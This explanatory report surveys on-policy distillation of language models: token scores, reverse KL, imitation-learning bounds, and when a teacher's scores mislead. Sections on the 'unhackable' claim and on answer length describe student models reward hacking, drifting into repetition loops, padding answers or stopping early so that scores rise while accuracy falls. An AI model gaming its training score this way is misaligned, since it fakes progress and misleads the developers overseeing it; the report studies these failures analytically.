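# Can a teacher model reliably score student outputs unlike those it was trained on?

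## How a teacher model scores a student's own answers

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable. The student writes answers to a set of prompts, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) in those answers. Training then makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the teacher rated as more probable than the student did, and less likely to write the others. Developers use the method late in a model's training, after the model has learned language and general knowledge from a large body of text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 among the model families trained with it.

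The teacher assigns probabilities to text that the student wrote and that the teacher might never have written itself. The student may format its answer oddly, reason in an unusual way or make an early mistake, but the method still uses the teacher's probabilities for the rest of the answer as guidance. How reliable that guidance is remains an open question, and a good deal of research since early 2026 bears on it.

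### Next-token probabilities and distillation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prefix (the prompt plus any answer so far), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, the model draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats. A developer can also feed in a finished answer from any source and read off the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prefix before it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher only computes probabilities for what the student has written.

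Older forms of distillation train the student to predict each next token of the teacher's text or of a fixed set of good answers. The student therefore practises only on prefixes from a more competent writer, but once in use it has to continue its own. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a cascade, in which an early error can spoil later predictions because each one depends on the tokens before it. A student trained only on the teacher's text has had no practice in recovering from errors such as a wrong sum or a misread question.

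*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Kevin Lu for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the student only finds out whether its final answer was right, which is like playing alone and hearing the result at the end of each game. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a model's way of choosing its next action and "on-policy" training uses only output from the model being trained.

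Two papers from June 2023 applied the idea to language models in roughly its present form. Agarwal and colleagues borrowed it from imitation learning, a branch of robotics and game-playing research in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. They distilled a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 million to 800 million. On summarisation, translation and school arithmetic, the students improved roughly twice as much as they did under older methods. Agarwal and colleagues note that the student must already write text of adequate quality for the teacher to give feedback on, and all of their students had first gone through ordinary supervised training. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) worked with models of up to 13 billion parameters and proposed reverse KL divergence, the measure of disagreement that most later work uses.

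### Reverse KL divergence and the token score

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token that the student wrote at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before it. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probability and $p_S$ for the student's, the token score is

$$a_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A token's score is positive when the teacher gives the token more probability than the student did, and negative when the teacher gives it less. Training reinforces tokens with positive scores and suppresses those with negative scores. Adding up or averaging the token scores in a rollout (one complete answer that the student samples during training) gives an answer score.

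In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and the student writes "5 × 4 = 20" because it adds before multiplying. For simplicity, the answer has only three tokens.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| × 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| = 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

The answer's token scores sum to −2.88 and average −0.96. Whether to use the sum or the average matters when answers differ in length. Nearly all of the total comes from the first token. The wrong result, 20, gets a slightly positive score because it is the obvious continuation of "5 × 4 =".

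The reverse KL divergence is the average, over the student's own samples, of log student probability minus log teacher probability. At a single prefix that means a sum over the vocabulary, with the student's probabilities as weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\bigl[\log p_S(v) - \log p_T(v)\bigr].$$

Suppose the student's only candidates for the opening token are 5, 24 and 14, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the teacher gives them 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95. The three token scores are then −3.00, −2.71 and +2.25. Their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −2.38, so the reverse KL at this prefix is 2.38 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The score of a single sampled token is therefore an unbiased but noisy estimate of the negative reverse KL.

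Forward KL swaps the roles of the two models and uses the teacher's probabilities as weights. It trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write, whereas reverse KL trains it to avoid outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability. Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL as their standard loss for on-policy training and found that the best loss varied with the task.

Implementations also differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Li and colleagues distinguish three versions, which compare the two models on the sampled token alone, on the *k* most probable tokens, or on the whole vocabulary. The sampled-token version is the most common and takes the least compute, but Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that suppressing a token doesn't show the student which token to use instead. A gradient step against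 the sampled token raises the raw scores of all the others in proportion to the probability that the student already gives them. In the example, a step against 5 raises the raw score of 24 three times as much as that of 14, although 14 is correct and the teacher strongly prefers it. Later rollouts that open with 24 or 14 can correct this if the student samples them.

### One training step

Each step in the Thinking Machines recipe begins with the student writing answers, by default four to each of 64 prompts. As the student writes, the software stores the probability it gave each token.

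The teacher then processes the student's answers. Because every token is already there, it can compute the probabilities for all positions of an answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating text of the same length. Subtracting the student's stored log probabilities from the teacher's gives one score per token. This requires no human labels, answer key or separate grading model. It also works on unfinished answers, because each token gets its own score.

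The update uses token scores the way reinforcement learning uses rewards, multiplying each token's score by the gradient that would make that token more probable. Each update changes the student slightly and leaves the teacher fixed, and the next step uses new samples from the updated student. The company reports that this method matched reinforcement learning on competition mathematics at a fraction of the cost.

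The recipe credits each token with only its own score, so the opening 5 in the arithmetic example receives −3.00 regardless of what follows. Gu and colleagues instead credit a token with its own score plus all later ones, so an early choice is also penalized for problems it causes later. Under their method, the 5 would receive −2.88 and the "× 4" would receive +0.12. Lu acknowledges that counting later tokens is mathematically more correct, but found no benefit from it in practice.

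### The ice-cube example

The post includes a real wrong answer with its token scores. The problem is the first one on the *Try Yourself* page of SimpleBench, a benchmark of trick questions about everyday situations. Someone puts four ice cubes into a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. An average of five cubes per minute went into the pan while it was frying an egg. The task is to find how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan.

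The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as a problem about averages. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, answers the question correctly when it works alone. It gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the phrases that led to the student's mistake. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the arithmetic before it.

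This is a single example, chosen by advocates of the method, and the teacher in it had the right answer. It does show that an error can stand out in the scores where it first appears and be undetectable a few lines later, because each token score compares the probabilities two models assign after the same prefix. If the teacher's probabilities don't reveal the error where the student makes it, the scores may not reveal the wrong conclusion at the end either.

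### The claim that the signal is "unhackable"

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what developers wanted it to measure. It is a common problem with reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people will like an answer, because a student in training can find text that the network scores too highly. By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always goes with a high probability of desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view". A low value therefore shows agreement with the teacher, and if the teacher regularly makes a certain mistake, a student that makes it equally often has a reverse KL of zero.

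Repetitive text casts doubt on the claim even in this narrow sense. In 2023, Gu and colleagues reported reward hacking in which students, especially small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. They countered it by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's during sampling. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Mismatch Matters*. They took loops that students had fallen into during training, built prefixes with more and more copies of the repeated passage, and computed both models' probabilities for what came next. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued from such loops, always taking its most probable token, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

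The score is accurate in that the teacher does assign a high probability to the next repetition, but text that is probable after a given prefix is not necessarily desirable. If the reverse KL were exactly zero on every prefix the student can reach, both models would write the same answers with the same probabilities, and the student would loop no more often than its teacher. Training runs stop short of that point, and before then a student can lower the measured divergence by drifting into text that both models predict easily.

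### Three ways a student's text can be unfamiliar

*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher model's strong performance on its own does not guarantee reliable guidance on prefixes written by a student. Problems arise with unfamiliar prefixes, which are common in the student's writing but rare in the teacher's training data or the teacher's own writing. A prefix can be unfamiliar because of its format, its style of reasoning, or an error it contains.

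Even differences in format, the shallowest kind, can affect a teacher's scores. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tag that opens a stretch of reasoning. The student writes it as three tokens, starting with the bare angle bracket. The teacher splits the same characters differently, with the bracket and the first two letters of the word in one token, so it gives the bare bracket a low probability even though the text is identical. In the paper's mathematics experiments, leaving such special tokens out of the score raised the student's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%. Prompt wording also matters. Li and colleagues kept the problems the same and changed only the instructions around them to match the teacher's earlier training, and accuracy rose on all three of their benchmarks.

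Models can also differ more deeply, in how they reason. One model may try small cases where another sets up an equation at once, and the second may find every line of the first's answer improbable even when every line is correct. Li and colleagues call these styles "thinking patterns" and measure the compatibility of two models by the share of their most probable next tokens that they have in common. The method is meant to make the student write more like the teacher, so it is working as intended when it penalizes a different style. The penalty becomes misleading when someone takes it as a sign that the reasoning is wrong.

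In the remaining case, the prefix contains a mistake. The student has written "5 × 4 =", and the teacher can now give the higher probability either to a token that starts a correction or to the token that completes the wrong calculation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, argue that scores computed after an error cannot directly correct the step that caused it and may reinforce the path the student is already on. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that the error itself does harm, beyond the effect of unfamiliar text. In its experiments, teachers finished answers that students had begun, and on wrong answers the teachers' accuracy fell markedly the later they took over. The paper's training method therefore keeps all of a correct answer but only the opening of a wrong one.

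A single rollout can be unfamiliar in all three respects, and we can't tell from a teacher probability of 0.03 whether the cause is a split tag, an unusual but valid step, or a mistake.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Researchers who call a teacher's score reliable, or unreliable, may have any of four properties in mind.

One kind of reliability is ranking, where the teacher gives correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. Picking the best of several answers requires only this.

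Getting the sign of the score right is a stricter requirement than ranking answers correctly, because each correct answer must score above zero and each wrong one below it. If a correct answer scores −0.1 and a wrong one −0.3, the ranking is right, but the correct answer's score has the wrong sign, and an update on that answer alone would make it less likely. Such cases are expected because the average token score at any prefix equals minus the reverse KL. The reverse KL is never negative, so scores on the student's own text tend to fall below zero whatever its quality. Fu and colleagues found that most sampled tokens scored negative at the first training step.

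The score is reliable for correction at a single position if it favours a next token that leads towards a right answer, given what the student has written so far. Before an error, that token avoids the mistake, as in the ice-cube example. After an error, it begins to go back and fix the mistake, which a teacher may fail to favour even if it can steer the student away from errors beforehand.

Finally, a teacher's score can be judged by whether training on it makes the student more accurate. An outcome check measures this by automatically testing the final answer without involving the teacher. Good ranking does not guarantee an improvement. Li and colleagues compared two teachers that ranked one student's answers about equally well, and only one of them improved the student. They suspect that the other teacher's token scores largely cancelled out when the update combined them, but they have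 not verified this. A falling reverse KL, which measures the student's divergence from the teacher, does not guarantee an improvement either. When Yang and colleagues trained a student only on problems it had got wrong in at least a quarter of its attempts, the divergence kept shrinking while accuracy on held-out problems declined.

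## What theory guarantees about the teacher's score

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes theory specific to on-policy distillation as relatively limited. Most of the available guarantees come from imitation learning, from which Agarwal and colleagues borrowed the method.

### DAgger and the expert's ability to recover

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which became imitation learning's standard remedy for cascading errors. First, an expert performs the task and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner performs the task, the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would take there, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the developer keeps the version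 that does best on a validation set. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with steering labels from a human, and on Super Mario Bros., with labels from a near-optimal planning program.

Their error bounds show what the extra labels buy. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into. The learner's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as $n^2\varepsilon$, because a mistake at any step can spoil all the steps after it. If $\varepsilon$ is instead the rate of disagreement in the learner's own situations, the bound becomes

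$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,n\,\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to it if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a 100-step task with a 1% error rate, the first bound allows 100 extra mistakes, or one at every step. With $u = 2$, the second allows two.

The value of $u$ stays small if the expert can get back to its normal course within a few steps of a mistake, but in the worst case it grows in proportion to $n$ and DAgger loses its advantage over ordinary imitation. DAgger therefore needs an expert that acts well wherever the learner's mistakes lead, including states the expert would never have reached on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), which studies teachers with access to extra information, has a similar quantity in its bound. This "recoverability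 parameter" is the worst loss from taking one arbitrary action and then following the teacher.

For a mathematics problem marked only right or wrong at the end, $u$ is the most that one student token can lower the teacher's chance of finishing correctly. If one wrong token can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure, $u$ is close to 1, and the bound is no better than the one for training on the teacher's own answers.

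A flawed expert can still be useful. Song and Zheng cite a 2026 result by Sriraman and colleagues for the case where a known random process corrupts the expert's actions. Learning from recordings of the expert can then take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a learner that can query the expert interactively needs only polynomially many. But the learner has to know how the corruption works, and developers usually don't know this about a language model's errors on unfamiliar prefixes.

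### Predicting a flawed text and correcting it

A driving instructor asked what to do with two wheels on the grass will explain how to get back on the road. A language model only predicts how the text continues. Its prediction matches good advice as long as the text so far is what a competent writer would have written, but the two can differ after a mistake.

For example, suppose 95% of the worked solutions in a teacher's training data come from careful writers, who get a certain step wrong 1% of the time, and 5% come from careless writers, who get it wrong half the time. If a solution contains this mistake, the chance that its writer is careless rises from 5% to 72%. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will then put more probability on further careless work. That prediction is accurate, but it's bad advice for a student trying to reach the right answer.

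In practice, teachers are trained to do more than predict text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for noticing and correcting its mistakes, which makes corrections more probable. Only experiments can show how large this effect is for a given teacher and a given student's mistakes. DAgger's theorem takes the size of $u$ as given, and nothing in the way a language model computes its probabilities makes $u$ small.

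### What a small reverse KL does guarantee

There is another guarantee, which doesn't depend on how the teacher behaves after a mistake. It concerns the reverse KL over whole answers. A model's probability for a whole answer $y$ is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging over the student's own answers gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

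$$D = \mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, P_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S}\Bigl[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S}\Bigl[\sum_t a_t\Bigr].$$

Here $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the two models' probabilities for complete answers, so $D$ is the negative of the average answer score, where an answer's score is the sum of its token scores. A developer can estimate $D$ by scoring fresh rollouts.

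Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns $D$ into a limit on behaviour. For any set $A$ of answers,

$$P_S(A) \le P_T(A) + \sqrt{D/2}.$$

Let $A$ be the wrong answers to some problem. If the teacher gets the problem wrong 5% of the time and $D$ is 0.02, the student gets it wrong at most 15% of the time. This holds even if the teacher's guidance on unfamiliar prefixes is poor, because a student with a small enough $D$ seldom writes text that the teacher seldom writes. The same bound applies to loops, malformed text and any other kind of answer the teacher seldom writes.

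For very rare kinds of answer, a different inequality is stronger. Sorting answers into two groups can't increase the divergence between the models, and it follows that

$$P_S(A) \le \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln\bigl(1/P_T(A)\bigr)}.$$

When $D = 1$, a kind of answer that the teacher writes once in a million attempts can make up at most 12% of the student's output. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit of 71%.

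Both bounds weaken as answers get longer, because $D$ adds up over all the tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, $D = 0.02$ means an average divergence of only 0.00002 nats per token. At a more typical 0.01 nats per token, $D$ is 10. Pinsker's inequality then sets no limit, and the other bound still allows the student to write once-in-a-million answers 77% of the time. The bounds are therefore useful only when the student already writes almost exactly like its teacher.

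Training may also fail to find a student close to the teacher, even when one exists. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) constructs a two-step task with two candidate students, one of which almost matches the teacher. The bad student often reaches a state that the good one almost never reaches, but where the good one would diverge sharply from the teacher. An algorithm that compares both candidates on the bad student's rollouts therefore prefers the bad one, and if training starts with the bad student, every later round keeps it. The result holds for a family of common losses, including both directions of KL. The example proves that these losses carry no general guarantee, but it doesn't predict that they will fail in real training, which adjusts a network gradually rather than choosing between two fixed candidates.

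Liu, Wei and Zimmert also give positive results for an algorithm that discounts prefixes the candidate under evaluation would rarely write. How much data it needs depends on how much less probable an answer can be under the teacher than under the student, and that gap can be very large for unfamiliar text. If the teacher provides only its probability for the token the student wrote, as in the most common version of on-policy distillation, the data needed in the worst case can grow almost in proportion to the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

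### Training each token on its immediate score

The guarantee above concerns the whole answer, but the standard recipe doesn't follow the gradient of the whole-answer divergence. Write $s_t$ for the gradient of the student's log probability for the token at position $t$. The update that reduces $D$ fastest is

$$-\nabla D = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \Bigl(\sum_{k \ge t} a_k\Bigr) s_t\Bigr],$$

which is the rule that Gu and colleagues follow. The common recipe drops the scores with $k > t$. Fu and colleagues call the missing part the bias of token-level training.

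Suppose, for example, that both models open an answer with method A half of the time and method B the other half. After A, the student's text matches the teacher's exactly. After B, it diverges by 2 nats however long training lasts, because the student is too small to carry out B properly. The opening token scores zero whether it begins A or B, so training on immediate scores leaves the choice at fifty-fifty and $D$ at 1. Training with the whole-answer gradient reduces the student's use of B to 12%, which lowers $D$ to 0.57. This conflict would not arise for a student that could match its teacher after every prefix, because the later scores that immediate-score training drops would all eventually be zero.

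The argument for dropping them anyway is that they add noise. Fu and colleagues assume that the token scores and the gradients $s_t$ are bounded. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the variance is then at most of order $n^2$ for the token-level update and $n^4$ for the whole-answer update. The same assumptions give a tighter bound of order $n^3$ for the whole-answer update, because $s_t$ averages to zero given its prefix, which makes gradients at different positions uncorrelated. These are all upper bounds, and the actual variances may be far lower. The assumption of bounded scores is doubtful for unfamiliar text, where a teacher probability near zero produces a huge negative score. Fu and colleagues found more extreme scores at several of the later positions in long rollouts.

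They illustrated the trade-off with a toy experiment in which a network of about 4,000 parameters moves a point along a line. In one task the point starts at +2 and should reach −3, and the other task is its mirror image. A single student learned both tasks, each from its own teacher. A discount factor set the weight of later scores, from 0 (immediate scores only) to 1 (the full sum). With immediate scores, the student moved towards both targets in all three random seeds. With the full sum, it often settled in the wrong region, and in several runs the gradient variance at high discount factors stayed at least ten times as high as at low ones. Later experiments with a language model gave similar results. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried a range of discount factors on a student with 1.5 billion parameters, and none beat immediate scores on problems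 from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

### A navigation task with an unreliable teacher

These failures may come from high variance, or from errors in the later scores, which spread to earlier tokens when the scores are added up. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, built a simulation that helps to separate the two explanations. A point moves across a plane for up to 50 steps. The teacher has learned to steer it towards one target and the student towards another. The angle between the targets sets how far the student's early rollouts stray from the teacher's usual path. The teacher had little practice far from that path in training, so its advice there is poor.

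At angles of 30° and 45°, both kinds of training redirected the student to the teacher's target. From 60° to 90°, training on summed scores failed, while training on immediate scores still worked. Immediate scores probably still worked because the first few moves take place near the start, where the teacher is competent, and once the student has corrected those, its later positions become familiar to the teacher too.

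Zhang and colleagues then replaced the learned teacher with one that moves optimally from every position. Training on summed scores now succeeded despite a large initial mismatch, though it could converge a little more slowly, as one would expect from extra variance. The new teacher is the kind of expert that DAgger's bound favours, because it is competent in whatever positions the learner reaches.

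The paper also gives a formula for the error when each score contains independent random noise whose size grows in proportion to its position. The squared error of the summed score at the first token then grows with the cube of the rollout's length. Over 50 steps, it reaches nearly 43,000 times the squared error of the first token's immediate score. The paper assumes both that the noise grows this way and that it is random. Random noise averages out over many rollouts, but if a teacher consistently gives higher scores to continuing an error, averaging doesn't remove that bias.

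### Does the teacher's signal fade?

Liu, Lou and colleagues propose a mechanism they call supervision fidelity decay, in which the teacher gives less and less probability to its most likely next token as the student's text gets longer. They measured such a decline by having a teacher continue student answers of different lengths. They also offer four propositions to explain why the decline should weaken training, but these are less secure than the measurements.

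One concerns the teacher's ability to tell the student's options apart. Let $\Delta$ be the variance of the teacher's log probability over the tokens that the student might write at some position. If $\Delta$ is zero, the teacher rates them all alike and can't steer the student between them. The printed bound is

$$\Delta \le (\ln |V|)^2 - H^2,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln |V|$, when all tokens are equally probable, so the bound would force the teacher's signal to vanish as its uncertainty grows.

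The bound is false in general. One counterexample is a teacher with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that gives one token a probability of $10^{-10}$ and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If the student gives half of its probability to that token and half to another, the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.0002, but the variance is about 33. The proof in the appendix assumes that no token's log probability falls below $-\ln |V|$, so every token must have a probability of at least $1/|V|$. Since the probabilities add up to one, only a uniform teacher satisfies this, and for such a teacher the variance is zero.

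A weaker bound, $\Delta \le w^2/4$, does hold if the teacher's log probabilities for all the tokens that the student might write lie within a range of width $w$. A teacher can thus spread its probability over many possible next tokens and still strongly penalize the one the student is most likely to write.

The next proposition is that drift reinforces itself, because training without the teacher's signal strengthens the student's existing habits and so carries it further into unfamiliar text. The algebra in the appendix suggests that training weakens those habits instead. Suppose a uniform teacher gives 1/3 to each of three tokens and the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The token scores are −0.59, +0.11 and +1.20, so training makes the student's favourite token less likely and its choices more random. The extra randomness might also carry the student into unfamiliar text, but by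 a different mechanism from the one proposed. The argument also assumes that each divergent token increases the distance from the teacher's usual text, which excludes by assumption the kind of recovery that DAgger's $u$ depends on.

Another proposition treats the teacher's confidence, meaning the probability of its favourite token, as a gauge of how familiar a prefix is. It assumes that the teacher is smooth, so that its probabilities change by at most $\beta$ times the distance between two prefixes. Then

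$$\text{confidence on familiar text} - \text{confidence on the student's text} \le \beta \times \text{distance}.$$

A large fall in confidence therefore implies a large distance from familiar text. The inequality does not support the paper's reverse conclusion, that high confidence means the prefix is close to the teacher's area of competence. A teacher can be highly confident about the next word of a repetition loop that it would almost never start. In one of their own training runs, Liu, Lou and colleagues gave a very large reward for teacher confidence, and the student tended to produce repetitive text.

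The remaining proposition is correct but modest. Even if the teacher rates all the current options equally, its confidence at the next step can depend on which option the student takes. The proof is an example with three tokens, where one leaves the teacher nearly certain about the next step and the other two leave it completely uncertain. The paper's training method is based on this difference, but the example doesn't show that the more confident branch leads to a correct answer.

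### A better teacher can make the student worse

Even a teacher that gives sound advice after every prefix may give advice that the student can't use. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, judge each token by its advantage for the student, which is the expected reward if the student writes that token and then finishes the answer itself, minus the expected reward if the student had chosen the token too. They study a single small update with forward KL, which mixes a little of the teacher's distribution into the student's. Write $S$ and $T$ for the student's and teacher's next-token distributions after a prefix $h$, $S^{+}$ for the student's distribution after the update, $\eta$ for the size of the step and $A$ for the advantage. Then

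$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim S^{+}}[A(h,v)] = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v \sim T}[A(h,v)].$$

The update helps the student at this prefix if the teacher's tokens are, on average, good for the student, and harms it if they are not. It can harm the student even if the teacher is better at the task overall.

Their example has two steps: a choice between a safe and a difficult route, then success or failure. The numbers below come from setting its one free parameter to 0.1 and applying the same update repeatedly, which moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher.

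| | Student at the start | After one update ($\eta = 0.1$) | Lowest point | Back to the starting level | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the difficult route | 10% | 17% | 45% | 80% | 90% |
| Succeeds on the difficult route | 10% | 17% | 45% | 80% | 90% |
| Succeeds on the safe route | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds overall | 82% | 77% | 70% | 82% | 90% |

The student learns to attempt the difficult route before it can complete it. Its success rate returns to its starting level only after it has covered seven-eighths of the distance to the teacher, and a student without the capacity to get that far would end up less successful than when it started. The theorem is for forward KL, but in this example the token scores of reverse KL push the student in the same direction. Choosing the difficult route scores ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.20, even though it is a mistake for this student.

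In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, a small step towards the teacher improves the student whenever the teacher is better on average, which looks like a more favourable result. "Better" can't mean a higher overall success rate, because the teacher in the table has the higher rate and the first step still does harm. The two results are consistent if "better" refers to how well the teacher chooses the next token when the student finishes the answer.

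Adding an ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't always solve the problem. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight on imitation, there is a task of this kind in which the combined update still lowers the success rate. With the numbers in the table, the update lowers the success rate when the weight on imitation exceeds about 0.26 times the weight on reward.

They also looked for the effect in real models. In 512 answers by a student with 1.7 billion parameters, they replaced one token with the first choice of a 4-billion-parameter teacher and let the student finish. At the position where the two models disagreed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. They didn't test replacements drawn from the student's own alternatives, so some of these reversals may come from changing the token at all,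 whatever the replacement. The near-zero net effect of replacing single tokens also doesn't show what happens when training shifts thousands of them together. With the same pair of models, a full run of reverse-KL distillation raised the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 14.7% to 32.6%.

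## How answer length distorts the score

Training needs only a score for each token, but developers often want one score for a whole answer, to pick the best of several answers or to plot progress during training. They can add up the token scores or average them. Either way, the result depends on the answer's length, so wrong answers can rank above correct ones.

### A short wrong answer against a long correct one

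Suppose a student answers the same problem twice (all numbers here are invented). One answer is a wrong guess of 40 tokens, with an average score of −0.05 per token. The other is a correct solution of 1,000 tokens, with an average score of −0.02 per token. The correct solution has the higher average, but its scores add up to −20 and the guess's add up to −2, so the guess ranks higher if the developer compares sums.

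The sum accurately compares how likely the student and the teacher are to write a given text. A sum of −2 means the student is about 7 times as likely as the teacher to write that exact guess, and −20 means it is nearly 500 million times as likely to write that exact solution. A long solution can be worded in many ways, and small differences in preference multiply over 1,000 tokens. Scores on a student's own text tend to be negative, so each additional token tends to lower the sum, whether or not the answer is right.

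The usual remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, does this in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers and a similar log ratio serves as the score. Averaging puts both answers on a per-token scale, whereas part of the gap between summed scores reflects the answers' lengths.

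In the example, averaging ranks the correct solution above the guess, but it also rewards an answer for leaving out the difficult part. Suppose that 990 of the solution's tokens score +0.01 each, and that the ten tokens that determine the approach score −3 each, because the student gives each a probability near 1 and the teacher gives each 5%. The total is −20.1 and the average about −0.02, as before. Suppose also that the student's third answer only restates the problem, in 40 tokens. The teacher gives these tokens a slightly higher probability than the student did, so they average +0.03. The restatement's total and average are both higher than the correct solution's, although it contains no answer.

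### The cost of a repetition loop

Very long answers can also score too well. Suppose the teacher has a 0.001 probability of entering a repetition loop at some step. The student's probability can't exceed 1, so the score for that step can't fall below ln 0.001, or about −6.9. The repeated text is then easy for both models to predict, so its tokens score close to zero. Over 8,000 such tokens, entering the loop lowers the average score by less than 0.001 nats per token.

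That is less than a tenth of the 0.01 nats per token that the previous section used as a typical value. A student that loops in every answer could therefore have a smaller divergence per token than one that writes sensible solutions in its own style. The calculation also holds when no single token starts the loop. If the teacher loops in one answer in a thousand and the student always loops the way the teacher does, the reverse KL over whole answers is ln 1,000, again 6.9 nats.

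| Invented answer | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem and stops | 40 | +1.2 | +0.03 |
| Wrong guess | 40 | −2 | −0.05 |
| Repetition loop | 8,000 | −6.9 | −0.0009 |
| Correct solution | 1,000 | −20.1 | −0.02 |

The correct solution has the lowest sum of the four, and its average is higher only than that of the guess.

### Padding and early stopping in training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, argue that students learn to exploit length in both directions. For padding, suppose that the reasoning in a wrong answer takes up $m$ tokens with a negative total $R$, and that the student then adds $k$ tokens of filler with an average score of $f$. The average score of the whole answer is

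$$\frac{R + k f}{m + k}.$$

A wrong answer of 400 tokens with a total score of −20 averages −0.05 per token. If the student pads it with zero-scoring tokens to 16,384 tokens, the length limit in these experiments, the average rises to about −0.001. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, endless padding moves the average toward the filler's own average score, rather than always toward zero as they state, so the effect of padding depends heavily on how the teacher scores the filler.

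Stopping an answer early raises its average score whenever the opening has a higher average than the whole answer. The restated problem in the table is an example.

Wang and colleagues show one training run that they label as padding and another for early stopping. In the padding run, the teacher is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the student is Qwen3-1.7B. In the early-stopping run, the teacher has 1.7 billion parameters and the student is Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version without Qwen's later training. Both teachers had received additional reinforcement learning. In both runs, the average score rose while accuracy fell. Answers in the padding run grew until the length limit cut them off before a final result. Late in the early-stopping run, the student wrote only very short, safe text.

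The paper's description of answer lengths is not entirely consistent, because the main text also reports that answers grew sharply in both runs. That can be right only if answers in the early-stopping run first grew and then collapsed. The same teacher and student do not always fail, since ordinary on-policy distillation with them elsewhere in the paper raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 4.5% to 28.1%.

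### How length could affect an update

The dilution explanation assumes that training pushes up the average score of an answer. But Wang and colleagues train each token on its immediate score, which *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes as the usual practice. Later tokens can't change that score, so a mistaken step that scores −3 still scores −3 even if 16,000 tokens of filler follow it.

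The rising average is also weaker evidence than it looks. Filler that scores near zero pulls a negative average towards zero, so we would see the same curve even if the answers had grown longer for a reason unrelated to the average.

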